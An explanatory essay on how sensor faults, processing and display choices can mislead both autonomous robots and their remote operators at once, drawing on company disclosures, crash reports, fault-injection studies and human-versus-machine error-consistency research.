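# Shared perception failures between robots and their remote operators

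## What the remote operator sees and why independence matters

Delivery robots, robotaxis and some humanoid robots work without a person beside them, but the companies that run them generally have remote operators who watch, advise or drive the robots over a network. An operator usually sees a robot's surroundings only through the robot's own cameras and other sensors. The robot's perception, which is the hardware and software that estimate what is around it from sensor signals, relies on the same sensors. A shared perception failure occurs when one fault misleads both the robot's perception and the operator who is there to catch its mistakes.

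Suppose mud on a delivery robot's front lens hides a child crouching on the pavement ahead. The robot's perception system does not detect the child, but a parked scooter narrows the path, so the robot stops and requests help. The operator opens the front camera's video, sees a scooter, a brown smear and what looks like open pavement, and approves a path around the scooter. Anyone standing on the kerb would have noticed the child, but neither the robot nor the operator could have, because both relied on the same obscured camera.

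That case is invented, but GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes two similar collisions in Chicago in March 2026. In one, a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a bus shelter. Serve's chief executive said that three internal sensors had failed at once, and that the glass was also hard to see on the robot's video. Clear glass is hard for different kinds of sensors to detect. Lidar measures distance with laser light, which passes through the glass or returns only a mirror-like reflection, while paired cameras need surface texture to work out depth, as a robotics commentator told The Food Institute.

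Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter, this time after a decision by a remote operator. A Coco vice president said that muted light had made the glass difficult to detect through the robot's sensors, and that the operator had chosen to steer around a post and through the shelter. He blamed the conditions and the operator's judgement, and denied that the sensors had malfunctioned. He may well be right, but an operator who can't see the glass through a working camera is little better off than one whose camera is broken.

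### From the scene to the operator's answer

A sensor receives light from the scene or a laser pulse reflected from it. Perception software converts the sensor's output into an environment model, which lists objects with their positions, sizes and predicted movements. Planning software uses that model to choose a path. A second branch carries sensor output to the operator. Software on the robot selects which camera feeds to send, compresses the video to fit a mobile connection and transmits it. The operator's computer decodes the video and displays it, often next to other machine output. The operator judges the scene and sends a reply, and the robot's software determines how to act on it. A shared sensor is one whose output feeds both branches.

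Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) lists what the robotaxi company's remote staff have on their screens: live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, a 3D graphic of what the car perceives around it, and a rewind function. These are not three independent views of the street. The graphic shows the output of the car's perception system, so it omits any pedestrian the system has missed. Rewinding helps when a bus has just blocked the view, but not when mud has been on the lens since morning.

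Other companies described their displays after Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of automated vehicles in February 2026. The collected replies open with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the truck developer Aurora. The robotaxi company Zoox said its tool shows staff what the driving system sees and hears, along with the actions it plans to take. Motional, also a robotaxi developer, said its agents have access only to exterior sensors and cameras. Motional meant this to reassure passengers about privacy, but it also describes all the evidence an agent has. None of these companies mentioned a separate view of the scene, one that does not pass through the sensors and processing used by the robot's perception.

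The operator's errors depend on the robot's because the two share a sensor, the picture is processed before the operator sees it, and the robot decides when to call and how to ask. With the muddy lens, the information is lost before the image reaches either the robot's software or the operator, so neither can recover it.

Processing can remove information the sensor captured or add something misleading. Compression may blur a small dark figure into the background. Camera selection may leave out the view with the better angle. Overlays are boxes, labels, paths or other machine output drawn on the operator's video, so the operator sees the perception system's interpretation together with the evidence for it. Privacy measures also alter the picture. Roman Nefedov, who heads autonomous delivery at the robot maker Avride, writes that the company's robots blur faces and licence plates before any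 image leaves them (Nefedov 2026, in *Context is king*).

The robot's decision to call matters because most operators see nothing until a request arrives. An unreported failure is a perception failure that the robot does not notice and so does not call the operator about. An operator who waits for calls gives no protection against it. Koopman (2022), in *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator*, objects that the promise "the vehicle will call for help" is circular because it assumes that the system reliably recognises when it is in trouble. That is perhaps the hardest thing to get right, and machine-learning systems are notorious for false confidence.

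Even when a robot calls for help, the operator starts from the robot's framing of the problem. In Waymo's example, a car at a construction site sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles, told Markey that its agents suggest or approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes. An operator who receives a question about cones will look at the cones and may miss a hazard elsewhere.

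Avride's design makes these entry points easier to separate. Every few seconds, each robot sends a snapshot to a vision-language model, a cloud program that describes images in words. If the model flags something unusual, such as a crime scene or wet cement, it alerts a remote assistant, who can then open the live feed. The decision to call the assistant therefore depends less on the onboard software, which no longer has to detect a problem before an alert is sent. However, the cloud model and the assistant still rely on the robot's cameras, as does the onboard perception in large part.

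Network delay and link loss separately limit remote operators by making the picture late or absent, whether or not the robot has perceived the scene correctly.

### When the picture is on the screen

The relevant difference between remote operators' roles is what the operator can see, and when. Under continuous monitoring, the operator watches the whole trip. New Atlas described this arrangement for the Coco 1, an older delivery robot whose operator viewed the street through several onboard cameras and listened for sirens through a microphone. Such an operator can catch an unreported failure if the cameras show it. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that Coco's next robot drives itself instead of relying on remote drivers.

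In remote assistance, a remote operator gives advice or information to a robot that keeps control of its own motion. The operator's view typically opens when the robot requests help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. Waymo says these agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. Tesla told Markey that its operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to vehicles at will. The operator therefore has not seen what led up to the problem, and at Waymo the whole exchange typically lasts seconds.

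*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Without that figure and a count of what the robots' perception missed, outsiders cannot work out what share of a robot's mistakes any human sees.

In "perception modification", a form of remote assistance, the operator edits the vehicle's environment model, for instance by deleting an obstacle that is not there. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the operator then needs the raw sensor data as well as the model and the planning data. An operator who had only the model would be checking the vehicle's perception against its own output. Raw data lets the operator catch a mistake of interpretation, although it still comes through the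 sensor that the vehicle uses.

In remote driving, the operator takes over steering and speed, usually from the same video. Tesla permits this as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Brecht and colleagues distinguish direct control, where the vehicle carries out the operator's commands, from shared control, where the vehicle checks each command and overrides it if a collision is imminent. Under shared control, the human acts first and the vehicle is the backup, but mud on the lens still obscures the view for both.

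### Layers, independence and common causes

To judge whether a system is safe enough, engineers count its safety layers, which are measures credited with stopping a hazard after another measure has failed. The remote operator becomes a safety layer when someone argues that the robot is acceptably safe partly because the operator would catch what the robot's perception misses.

Two safety layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's perception misses one hazard in 1,000 and that the operator misses one in 20 of the hazards they are shown. If the two are independent, only one hazard in 20,000 gets past both.

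Now suppose that a dirty or blinded shared sensor causes half of perception's misses, and that the operator misses every hazard in that half and one in 20 in the other half. The operator then misses 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05), or 52.5 per cent, of the hazards that perception misses, so about one hazard in 1,900 is missed by both. The operator is just as attentive as before, but the pair fails more than ten times as often as in the first calculation. Statisticians call the excess over the product of the two miss rates the covariance of the two failures.

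The figure of 52.5 per cent is a conditional miss rate, the share of hazards missed by the robot that the operator also misses after having a chance to judge them. Anyone arguing that the system is safe needs this rate, but an ordinary test of operators does not measure it. A test that uses clear video of random street scenes measures how often people miss hazards in general, and the hazards the robot has missed may be unusually hard to see. The conditional rate also excludes unreported failures, which the operator had no chance to judge, so anyone estimating the operator's total protection has to count those separately.

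A common-cause failure occurs when one event or condition makes two or more safety layers fail together. Mud on a shared lens is such a condition, and so is dim light, even when the lens is clean. A common-cause failure is different from a failure in one layer that triggers a failure in another. Suppose the lens is clean, but the perception software misclassifies a crouching child as a bin and adds the label "bin" to the video. The operator might have recognised the child without the label, but accepts it. In this case the software's error causes the operator's error, whereas mud causes both errors directly.

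A remote operator's error can also cause the vehicle to make one. Companies told Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave the car wrong information.

Which remedy works depends on this distinction. Removing the label, or showing it only after the operator has looked, keeps the perception system's error from causing the operator's. It doesn't help with the mud, for which the operator needs a clean lens or a separate view.

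### Two starting positions

Those who count the operator as protection argue that humans and software can make different mistakes even when they see the same images, because they process those images differently. Software trained on labelled images can fail on a person in a costume or a trailer shaped like a dog, while someone who has never seen either recognises them at a glance. People also know what a flagman's wave means and why a fire hose is lying across a road. Waymo told Markey that its cars contact remote staff in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and called this "a helpful safety redundancy". Nuro, which develops automated driving systems, listed the monitoring and auditing of remote assistance among its "multiple independent layers of protection", but did not explain how it had established that the layers were independent.

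The opposing position is that a human fed by the same sensors as the vehicle only interprets the same data and does not observe the scene independently. A safety driver in the seat hears a siren, feels a tyre burst and can turn to look out of the side window. Koopman notes that a remote operator may lack full visual coverage, sound, the feel of the road and other physical cues. He considers high-level guidance without a hard deadline, such as confirming that a flagman is waving the vehicle on, far easier than driving remotely at speed. But he rejects safety arguments that rely on the operator noticing trouble, or on the vehicle reliably alerting the operator to it.

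Several companies do not present remote assistance as a safety backup. Motional describes its remote assistance as support, not a failsafe. Waymo says its requests for assistance are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, and Interiano states that an Aurora truck should remain safe if nobody answers. If so, an operator who cannot see the problem may cause delay and inconvenience but does not make the vehicle less safe.

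That reply works for a moving vehicle that would have braked anyway, but it is weaker for a robot that has already stopped, because the operator's approval sets it moving again. May Mobility says its agents' approvals may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which its usual rules would have prevented. The vehicle still has to validate the suggestion, but it does so with the same perception system that may have missed the hazard.

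Much of the disagreement is over why perception misses things. A human looking at the same picture can add a great deal if the software misread a good picture, but almost nothing if the picture never contained the hazard. Public records do not separate these two cases. Brecht and colleagues reproduce a count from California's reports for 2021 of 2,629 disengagements, occasions when an automated driving system was switched off. Object detection was the largest single cause, with 708. Their examples for that category are difficult weather, which can also hide an object from the operator, and false detections caused by lighting, which a person looking at the video may quickly dismiss.

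## Sensor faults that affect the robot and the operator together

A fault in the lens, the camera or the electronics behind it can remove a hazard from the picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. It also describes what each fault does to the data. *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) starts with one error by a remote driver, failing to brake for an object in or approaching the vehicle's lane, and works backwards through the driver's training, the display, the network and the camera to identify 27 possible causes. Both papers include dirt, darkness, lost power and wrong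 calibration. Such faults can mislead the software and the operator at once, though often not to the same degree.

### Dirt, light and weather

Mud, water drops and ice on a camera lens hide or smear part of the scene for both the robot and its operator. A thick patch of mud is easy to notice, so the operator can refuse to answer, try another camera or send someone to look. A thin film of dust or condensation is harder to spot because it lowers the contrast of the whole image, which may look like overcast weather on a small screen. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) add in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* that dirt can also settle inside the lens, where wiping the outside won't remove it.

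Low sun or oncoming headlights can turn part of a camera image pure white, completely hiding any pedestrian in that area from both the software and the operator. The operator can usually tell that glare is the problem, but can't shade the lens with a hand or step to one side, as a person on the pavement would.

Darkness is a less obvious problem, because a black patch of pavement looks the same on video whether it is empty or holds someone in a dark coat. An operator expects a night scene to be dark and has no particular reason to distrust it. Lidar supplies its own light, so a robot equipped with it may detect a person at night whom the operator can't see on the video.

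Fog weakens both cameras and lidar. In their fault simulator, Possenti and colleagues reduce the strength of a lidar return by a factor of exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ is the share of light the fog removes per metre. They set σ at 3.912 divided by the visibility. With visibility of 100 metres, a return from an object 50 metres away keeps about 2 per cent of its clear-air strength. The laser pulse crosses the fog twice, but light from the object crosses it only once on the way to a camera, so by the same formula the object keeps about 14 per cent of its contrast on the video. Possenti and colleagues use the formula to grade the severity of simulated fog. It doesn't predict the range of any real lidar, but it shows why lidar is a poor backup for a camera in fog, which affects radar much less.

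The operator will recognise fog on the screen, but may not know how far they can see through it. Beyond a certain distance, a road with a stationary van on it looks the same as an empty one.

### Blind spots, misalignment and lost power

When an object is outside every camera's field of view, the robot's perception system and the operator both receive valid images with no sign that anything is missing. Kerbs, bollards and small children close to the bumper are obvious examples. The robot may have recorded the object while approaching and kept it in its environment model. An operator who joins later did not see the approach, and can review it only if the display has a rewind function like Waymo's and the operator thinks to use it.

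When a camera's calibration is wrong, objects still appear in the environment model, but in the wrong place. The perception software uses each camera's position and angle to turn pixels into places on the road. If a knock turns a camera by two degrees and the software keeps using the old angle, an object 20 metres ahead shifts sideways by about 70 centimetres in the model. That can be enough to show a cyclist beside the robot's path when he is in it.

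The street looks normal on the operator's screen. Hoffmann and Diermeyer point out that the display software also needs camera positions to arrange the views and show objects in the right place relative to the vehicle. If it uses the same outdated angle, a box drawn around the cyclist still fits him, and the line marking the robot's intended path still appears to pass him safely. The box and the line are consistent with each other, but both are misleading. Possenti and colleagues single out slow calibration drift as especially insidious because the vehicle keeps operating while its sensors' readings gradually diverge.

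A wrong time stamp causes a similar error with moving objects. If the stamp on a lidar reading is off by 0.2 seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second appears a metre away from where the camera recorded him, and software that combines the two sensors may list two cyclists or misplace the one. The operator can't see this error in plain video, but an overlay may help, because boxes that trail behind moving objects are a visible sign of bad timing.

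If power is lost or the data connection inside the robot breaks, the perception system receives no images and the operator sees a black screen or an error message. An operator would probably not approve a path in that situation. But if only one of several cameras fails and the display closes the gap with the remaining views, the operator may not notice that anything is missing.

### A frozen picture of an empty path

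Suppose a delivery robot has stopped at a driveway and asked for help, and its camera software keeps repeating the last good frame, which shows clear pavement. A child then sits down in front of the robot. The operator opens the feed, sees a sharp, well-lit image of the pavement as it was a few seconds earlier, and approves the path.

A frozen camera image is soon obvious when the robot is moving, because the scene should be changing. But remote assistance often begins after the robot has stopped, when even a live picture of an empty path barely changes. The operator may have to rely on a swaying branch or a passing car to tell that the picture is live. Automatic checks can detect repeated frames in systems that include them.

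If the camera or its driver software repeats a frame before the signal splits between the robot's perception system and the operator's video link, both the robot and the operator work from the stale image. If only the video link freezes, the perception system still has live data, and the robot may reject the operator's answer. Hoffmann and Diermeyer list several faults on the operator's side of the split, including lost data packets, data arriving out of order and a display that drops frames.

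A delayed picture is dangerous for the same reason, since it shows a scene that no longer exists. If the video is half a second old, the remote driver of a vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour is steering by the view from about 2.2 metres back. The camera, the video encoding, the network and the driver's reaction time all add to the delay. Hoffmann and Diermeyer also cite driving studies in which a varying delay was worse than a constant one.

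Network delay normally affects only the operator, because onboard perception doesn't depend on the mobile network. According to *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), earlier work on streaming video for remote driving mostly examined operators' awareness and link efficiency, and left open how an automated controller behaves when acting on late images. That question matters for robots whose driving software runs partly in a data centre.

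Plausible faults such as the frozen frame do more harm than obvious ones because they lead the operator to give a confident wrong answer that sets the robot moving. An operator who sees a black screen withholds approval, so the robot stays where it is, which delays the work. Asking operators to be more careful won't help much when nothing in the picture looks wrong. Plausible faults also tend to last longer, since nobody reports them for repair.

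It also matters whether a perception error overstates or understates a danger. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, separate the two kinds of error and test the difference on recorded traffic from German highways. In that traffic, false alarms had noticeable consequences only if they caused more than a second of persistent emergency braking. At 130 kilometres per hour, a one-second false alarm could cause a serious collision only if the next car was less than 20 metres behind, whereas a missed object could cause one without a car following that closely. An earlier highway study they cite found that, about 45 per cent of the time, cars were in a situation where understating a danger was relevant.

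On pavements and city streets, as on highways, missing an obstacle is generally more dangerous than stopping for one that isn't there, although stopping on a tram line is also dangerous. If the camera image freezes while the path is blocked, the robot waits unnecessarily after the path clears, but if it freezes while the path is empty, the robot may drive into something that has arrived since.

People can also interfere with sensors deliberately, and the robot and the operator may then receive the same false picture.

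### Experiments with injected faults

Researchers test how sensor faults affect a robot's perception by adding artificial faults to clean data and measuring what changes, a method called fault injection. Ceccarelli and Secci applied 130 versions of camera faults to street images from the KITTI dataset. They used 480 images for four detectors that work from a single camera and 500 for two that work from a stereo pair, altering only one image of each pair. They scored each detector on finding cars, using average precision, which falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. On clean images, all six scored between 86 and 90 per cent.

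Some camera faults severely impaired the detectors, but an operator sharing the robot's camera could probably still recognise the cars. When Ceccarelli and Secci averaged each pixel over a 10-by-10 block, no detector scored above 60 per cent, although the cars remained recognisable to the eye. Removing the colour pushed all four single-camera detectors below 10 per cent, although people can recognise cars in black-and-white films. None of the detectors had trained on images with altered colours, which may explain the drop.

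Dirt had surprisingly little effect, with average scores for locating cars in the image staying within three points of the clean ones across 36 dirt patterns. Raindrops were much worse, and the most damaging pattern cut the scores of the single-camera detectors to between 21 and 41 per cent. The small average effect of dirt doesn't rule out dangerous failures, because the score covers every car in hundreds of images. It didn't count children, and even if it had, a blob of mud that hid one crouching child would barely have changed it.

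Ceccarelli and Secci then tested a single-camera driving agent in a simulated town. They ran 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults, for a total of 2,700 trips and about 80 hours of simulated driving. The agent had four collisions with clean images, five when a single pixel was dead and six when dark stripes crossed the picture. Completely black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens produced the worst results. Most collisions happened during turns, and the agent generally still avoided the vehicle in front.

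Some trips with black images succeeded because the car drove blindly down a straight road and nothing was in the way. Any operator would spot this fault at once, but it didn't stop the software. A commercial robot should have a check for missing images, but the example shows that software doesn't necessarily detect faults that are obvious to a person.

These experiments are old by the standards of the field, and current robotaxis use far better models, often with lidar and radar as well. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often today's robots would fail. It may well still be true, though, that an image that looks worse to a person doesn't necessarily cause more software errors.

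None of Ceccarelli and Secci's 130 versions was a frozen frame. Other studies also favour conspicuous faults. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, simulates both a crashed camera and lost frames by turning the images black. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) made the vision data unavailable partway through a simulation of openpilot, an open-source driving system. A frozen frame, such as a repeated image of an empty road, is probably a harder test than black images or missing data.

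There is also little human data to compare with these numbers. Ceccarelli and Secci's remark that cars stayed recognisable is their own observation, since they tested no viewers. In a proper comparison, operators would view the same altered images, mixed with clean and frozen ones, under the time pressure of a real request. Researchers would record whether the operators found the hazard and, separately, whether they realised the picture was faulty. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, and without them we can't know how many "obvious" faults a busy operator notices.

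### Faults that affect only one side

Many faults affect the robot's perception but not the operator's video. An ageing laser shortens a lidar's range, a worn scanning mechanism narrows its field of view, and faulty filtering inside the sensor discards valid returns. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a system in which one module detects obstacles by lidar, another detects them by camera, and a third combines the two lists. Each module can fail in its own way. If the lidar module misses a pallet and the combining module wrongly relies on its output, the operator's video still shows the pallet.

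When a fault affects only lidar or radar, the operator can check the robot's perception, provided the company shows camera video and not just a 3D graphic built from the robot's detections. Of the 94 fault routines in Possenti and colleagues' simulator, 26 imitate hardware, calibration or software faults in lidar or radar, which would normally leave the video unaffected. These figures count types of fault and don't show how often each occurs on the road.

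The robot can also protect against the operator's failure to see a hazard. If the camera is muddy but the lidar is clean, the robot may detect the child that the operator can't see, and its software may reject the operator's approval. A broken monitor or a reflection on the operator's screen doesn't affect the robot's perception.

A combination of faults can remove this protection. Possenti and colleagues describe a lidar with an unbalanced scanner operating in fog, which produces shifting blind spots that are hard to tell from ordinary variation in the scene and that fault detection can miss. The same fog washes out the operator's video. They derived this possibility by combining known single faults, not from an observed accident, but it suggests that a lidar fault that doesn't affect the operator on a clear day may become a shared one in bad weather.

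### Crashes under remote control

Crash reports should show whether operators hit things their cameras didn't cover, but so far they don't. In July 2026, Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had for the first time listed a remote operator as the driver in a federal crash report, after one of its robotaxis crashed in Houston. By October there had been five collisions after a remote takeover, according to a later Electrek count relayed in UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. Tesla had filed 36 robotaxi crash reports in total.

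In July 2025 in Austin, the remote operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. The Houston car hit a tree stump in May. In August, one remotely operated car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 miles per hour, and another hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mile per hour.

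The published accounts don't support blaming camera coverage, although a stump, a kerb and the corner of a dumpster are the sort of things that disappear below or beside a camera's view. In the January crash, according to the narrative reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car had stopped, the operator took over and drove straight ahead, and the barricade scraped the front-left fender and tyre. The narrative gives no cause, and a blind spot at the corner, late video, a misjudged width or careless steering would each explain the scrape.

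Two details suggest that a shared perception failure may not fully explain the crashes. In at least three of the five cases, the car was stationary before the operator moved it. Its software may have stopped because it detected the obstacle, in which case the operator overrode a sound decision, but it may equally have stopped for another reason. It's unclear from the reports which happened. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also notes that a safety monitor was in the car in both of the earlier Austin crashes. The monitors had their own view of the street, but the collisions still happened. The quoted narratives don't indicate whether the monitors saw the obstacle or had time to act.

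The Coco robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter is still the clearer example, but there too it is hard to separate the effect of the poor view of the glass from that of the operator's judgement. To do so, investigators would need a recording of the operator's screen, with the delay at each moment, and the robot's own list of detected objects.

### Effects on the robot and on the operator

The final column is a judgement based on how each fault changes the picture, not a measured detection rate.

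| Fault | What perception receives | What the operator sees | Can the operator tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, water drops or ice on the lens | Missing or smeared areas | The same areas, as patches or blobs | Usually, but not what lies behind them |
| Thin film or light condensation | Lower contrast across the image | A slightly dull picture | Often not |
| Glare | White areas without detail; lidar largely unaffected | The same white areas | Usually |
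| Darkness | Noisy or black camera areas; lidar largely unaffected | A dark scene that may look empty | Knows it is dark, may miss what is hidden |
| Fog | Weak camera contrast and weak lidar returns; radar less affected | A pale scene that fades with distance | Yes, but not where the view ends |
| Blind spot | No data on the object, unless another sensor covers it | A complete-looking picture without the object | Rarely |
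| Frame frozen before the signal divides | An old image presented as current | The same old image | Rarely, if the robot is stationary |
| Frozen or delayed video link | Live data | An old scene | Sometimes, if the robot is moving |
| Wrong calibration | Objects in the wrong place | A normal street, possibly with a misplaced path line | Rarely |
| Wrong time stamps | Moving objects misplaced or duplicated | Normal video | Only if overlays trail behind objects |
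| Loss of power or data connection | No images | A black screen or error message | Yes, unless the display hides the missing view |
| Lidar fault | Missing, false or misplaced lidar points | Sound camera video | May see the missed hazard without knowing about the fault |

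## Whether people and perception software misread the same pictures

A robot's software can overlook a hazard or classify it as something harmless even when the lens is clean, the frame is current and the hazard is visible on the operator's screen. This is the most favourable case for a remote operator, because a person may correctly read the pixels that the software misread.

People interpret pictures using what they already know, such as that a child may follow a ball out from between parked cars, or that a man walking backwards with his arms raised is probably guiding a lorry. Software may lack this knowledge if its training data didn't convey it. Movement also helps the operator. A grey shape by the kerb may look like a rubbish bag in any single frame, but the operator can tell it is a dog as soon as it scratches itself.

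Examples like these are easy to find, but so are pictures that both people and software misread, such as those of the glass bus shelters in Chicago. To judge how much the operator's different way of seeing helps, we need to know how often people and software misread the same picture.

### Error consistency

Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare vision software with people. They recorded only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. If one observer is right on a share p of the images, the other is right on a share q, and their errors are unrelated, then:

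expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first term is the share of images that both get right, and the second is the share that both get wrong. Kappa compares this with the agreement actually observed:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of zero means the two observers agree no more than chance predicts. A positive value means their errors tend to fall on the same images, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

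Suppose an operator reads 90 of 100 images correctly and the software reads 80 correctly. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 80 images, kappa is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23.

With these accuracies, a kappa of 0.23, which seems low, means that both are wrong on five of the 100 images. The software misreads 20 images and the operator misreads five of those, so the conditional miss rate is 25 per cent, compared with the operator's overall miss rate of 10 per cent. If we swap the accuracies, so that the software is right on 90 images and the operator on 80, kappa is still 0.23, but the operator now misreads half of the images that the software gets wrong.

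Kappa is even more misleading when the software rarely fails. In the first section's invented example, perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and the operator also missed 52.5 per cent of those, which gives a kappa of only about 0.02. That figure alone would suggest that the errors were almost unrelated, because kappa takes in all the hazards that perception detected as well as the few it missed. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that the operator is a good backup.

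A published kappa can still be used to calculate how often people fail on the images that the software gets wrong, which is the more useful number. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance. Multiplying kappa by (1 − expected agreement) and halving the result gives the covariance, which is the rate of shared errors minus the rate expected by chance. People's failure rate on those images can then be calculated from the covariance and the two accuracies.

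### Have machine errors become more human?

In 2020, machine errors were very unlike human ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 image-recognition networks on the same pictures, which the people saw for 200 milliseconds each before choosing from 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, kappa, a measure of how far two observers err on the same pictures beyond chance, was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, then a standard network, and 0.33 between one person and another. The networks' errors were far more alike, with a kappa of 0.79 for the most similar pair. A person was therefore a much more independent check on such a network than a second network would have been.

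A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but the highest average kappa with people was only 0.28, reached by CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images paired with text. The most accurate model reached 0.17.

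Training data had a large effect on how much the networks' errors overlapped. On images restyled to look like paintings, two networks of different designs trained on the same photographs had a kappa of 0.56. Two networks of the same design, one trained on photographs and the other on restyled images, had a kappa of 0.09. If the same holds for driving software, a company could change how much the robot's errors overlap with its operators' just by retraining the robot.

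Later results still show a gap between people and models. *LAION-C* (2025), a test set of altered images for models trained on web-scale data, gave kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between the two. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that the general difference between people and models held up, but many reported differences between models were not statistically significant. They also relate kappa to the probability that one observer copies the other's answers. The people in these laboratory tests answered without help from a model, but an operator who sees the robot's labels can copy them.

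Some of the gap comes from how much detail each observer receives. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) list kappas of 0.26 to 0.31 for leading models on the benchmark from 2021, against 0.43 between people. When they blurred the images given to one of these models, its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to the human average of 72 per cent. The people had seen sharp images, but only for a fifth of a second, too briefly for human vision to take in much fine detail, so the blur gave the model roughly the same detail as the people.

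In remote operation, a difference in errors helps only if the operator is right where the software is wrong. The sharp images had let the model recognise some objects that people missed. If a robot's software works from full camera images while its operator watches compressed video, the software may have the same kind of advantage. Their errors would then differ, but partly because the operator makes additional ones.

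The newest general-purpose models make errors most similar to people's, though not consistently. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already tried to name. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four matched the average kappa between people, 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa with people, at 0.59, while its successors Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had 0.33 and 0.39. These rankings are uncertain because the test used only 80 images.

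The results look bleaker when kappa is converted to shared errors. Claude Opus 4.6 misnamed 18 of the 80 silhouettes. Judging by its kappa, an average person also misnamed about 14 of those 18, or 78 per cent, though people misnamed only 28 per cent of all the silhouettes. Claude Sonnet 5 misnamed 14 and had a much lower kappa, 0.32. By this usual measure its errors look unlike people's, but an average person would still have misnamed eight or nine of the 14.

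So machine errors have become more human-like, but by less than the rise from 0.07 to 0.59 suggests, because those two figures come from different kinds of image. On the 17 sets from 2021, the best kappa without added blur has risen only from 0.28 to 0.31. Robots don't generally use models like Claude to steer, but Avride already uses a vision-language model to decide when to alert a remote assistant, so the overlap between such models' errors and people's matters somewhat in practice.

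### Choosing the pictures and setting the standard

The choice of test images can make people look much better or worse than software. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction lowered people's recognition rate by 71 percentage points on average, but the software's by only 14. When other researchers let a network choose the crops instead, the network's recognition rate dropped by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one.

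A company that tests its operators with pictures of a costumed pedestrian or a dog-shaped trailer has the same problem. Engineers remember those pictures because the software failed on them and the right answer was obvious to the engineers. A picture in which nobody noticed the hazard is much less likely to enter the company's test collection, unless a crash revealed the hazard.

Human performance can also serve as a standard for the software. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu and colleagues proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the software's either. They ran experiments with people to determine how much of each change the software should tolerate. This is a sensible minimum, although Wolff and colleagues note that models now outperform people on some kinds of altered image.

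Meeting such a standard makes the robot safer but leaves fewer software errors for the operator to catch. In the example above, the software misread 20 images and the operator would have caught 15 of them. If developers fix exactly those 15, the software misreads only five images, all of which the operator also misreads. The conditional miss rate rises from 25 to 100 per cent, although the number of images that get past both is still five. The company can no longer claim that its operators catch three-quarters of the software's mistakes. A measured rate at which operators catch software errors is therefore valid only for the software version tested.

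### Disengagements marked as solvable

Studies of teleoperation, in which a person controls or guides a vehicle remotely, often assume that an operator can deal with object-detection failures. Brecht and colleagues sorted the causes of California's disengagements by whether teleoperation could solve them. They judged that it could solve problems with object detection, path planning, localisation, trajectory planning and lane detection, which together accounted for 2,082 of the 2,629 disengagements in 2021, or 79 per cent. They classed failures of actuators and software components as problems it could not solve.

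This was a judgement about whole categories, and Brecht and colleagues did not test it by showing the scenes to operators. It is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find situations in which an operator could, in theory, help a stopped vehicle continue its trip. If a car has stopped because its software takes a cloud of steam for a wall, a person watching the video can probably recognise the steam. According to Brecht and colleagues, the first version of perception modification was for this sort of problem.

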